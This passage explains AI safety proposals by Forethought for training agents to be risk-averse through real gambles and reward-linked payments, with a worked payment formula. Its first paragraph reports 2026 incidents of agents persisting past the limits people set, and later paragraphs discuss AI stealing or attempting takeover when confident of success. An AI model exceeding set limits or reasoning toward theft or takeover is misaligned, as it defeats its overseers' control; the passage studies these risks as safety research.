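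In several incidents in 2026, AI agents persistently pursued the goal of a task beyond the limits that people had set. These incidents are a good reason to worry about how agents pursue goals, but they aren't evidence of unbounded value, because an agent that cares only about finishing a task can be just as persistent until it finishes. To look for unbounded value, researchers could check whether agents keep gathering resources once a task is complete, or whether they would risk a finished task for a small chance of completing a thousand more. Agents may also persist less reliably on longer tasks, since models' errors tended to become more varied as tasks got longer.

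#### Paying agents to be cautious

Forethought suggests using reinforcement learning itself to make agents risk-averse. In *Resource Lottery Training*, developers would offer an AI real gambles, such as a choice between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, and reward the choices that fit the target utility function. They would then carry out the gamble and, subject to safety checks, let the AI spend what it receives.

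*Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning* would add payments to ordinary training tasks. The developers would choose the payments so that an agent with the target utility function gets the most expected utility by earning the most expected reward. For a reward R between 0 and 1 and Forethought's example utility function, one formula that works is

payment = −100 ln(1 − 0.5R) dollars

This pays $28.77 for a reward of 0.5 and $69.31 for a reward of 1. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.5 for certain, or take a risky approach with a 45% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise nothing. The risky approach pays $31.19 on average, so an agent that valued dollars linearly would choose it. But the expected reward of that approach is only 0.45, so training would discourage it, and the target agent would take the certain 0.5. Because risk aversion under CARA doesn't depend on wealth, developers wouldn't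 need to know how much the agent already had.

The incentive works only if the agent cares about the payments. An agent that pursued reward directly would also choose the sure 0.5, and would learn nothing about how to value money.

One commenter on Forethought's proposal found it strange to expect that we won't know how to stop a superintelligent AI from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, but will know how to make it want this in a risk-averse way. Forethought's best answer is that risk aversion is an easier training target. Developers can calculate which gamble an agent should choose, whereas they often can't tell whether millions of lines of code follow their instructions. Many goals are also compatible with caution about resources, so training could miss the intended goal and still produce a cautious agent. However, one co-author said he wasn't confident that risk aversion would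 carry over to very different situations if a model was badly misaligned.

Too much risk aversion would also cause trouble. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. And even extreme risk aversion about resources won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain it can take over, because it would see little risk in trying. Forethought's proposal therefore targets earlier systems, which would still have reason to doubt they would succeed.
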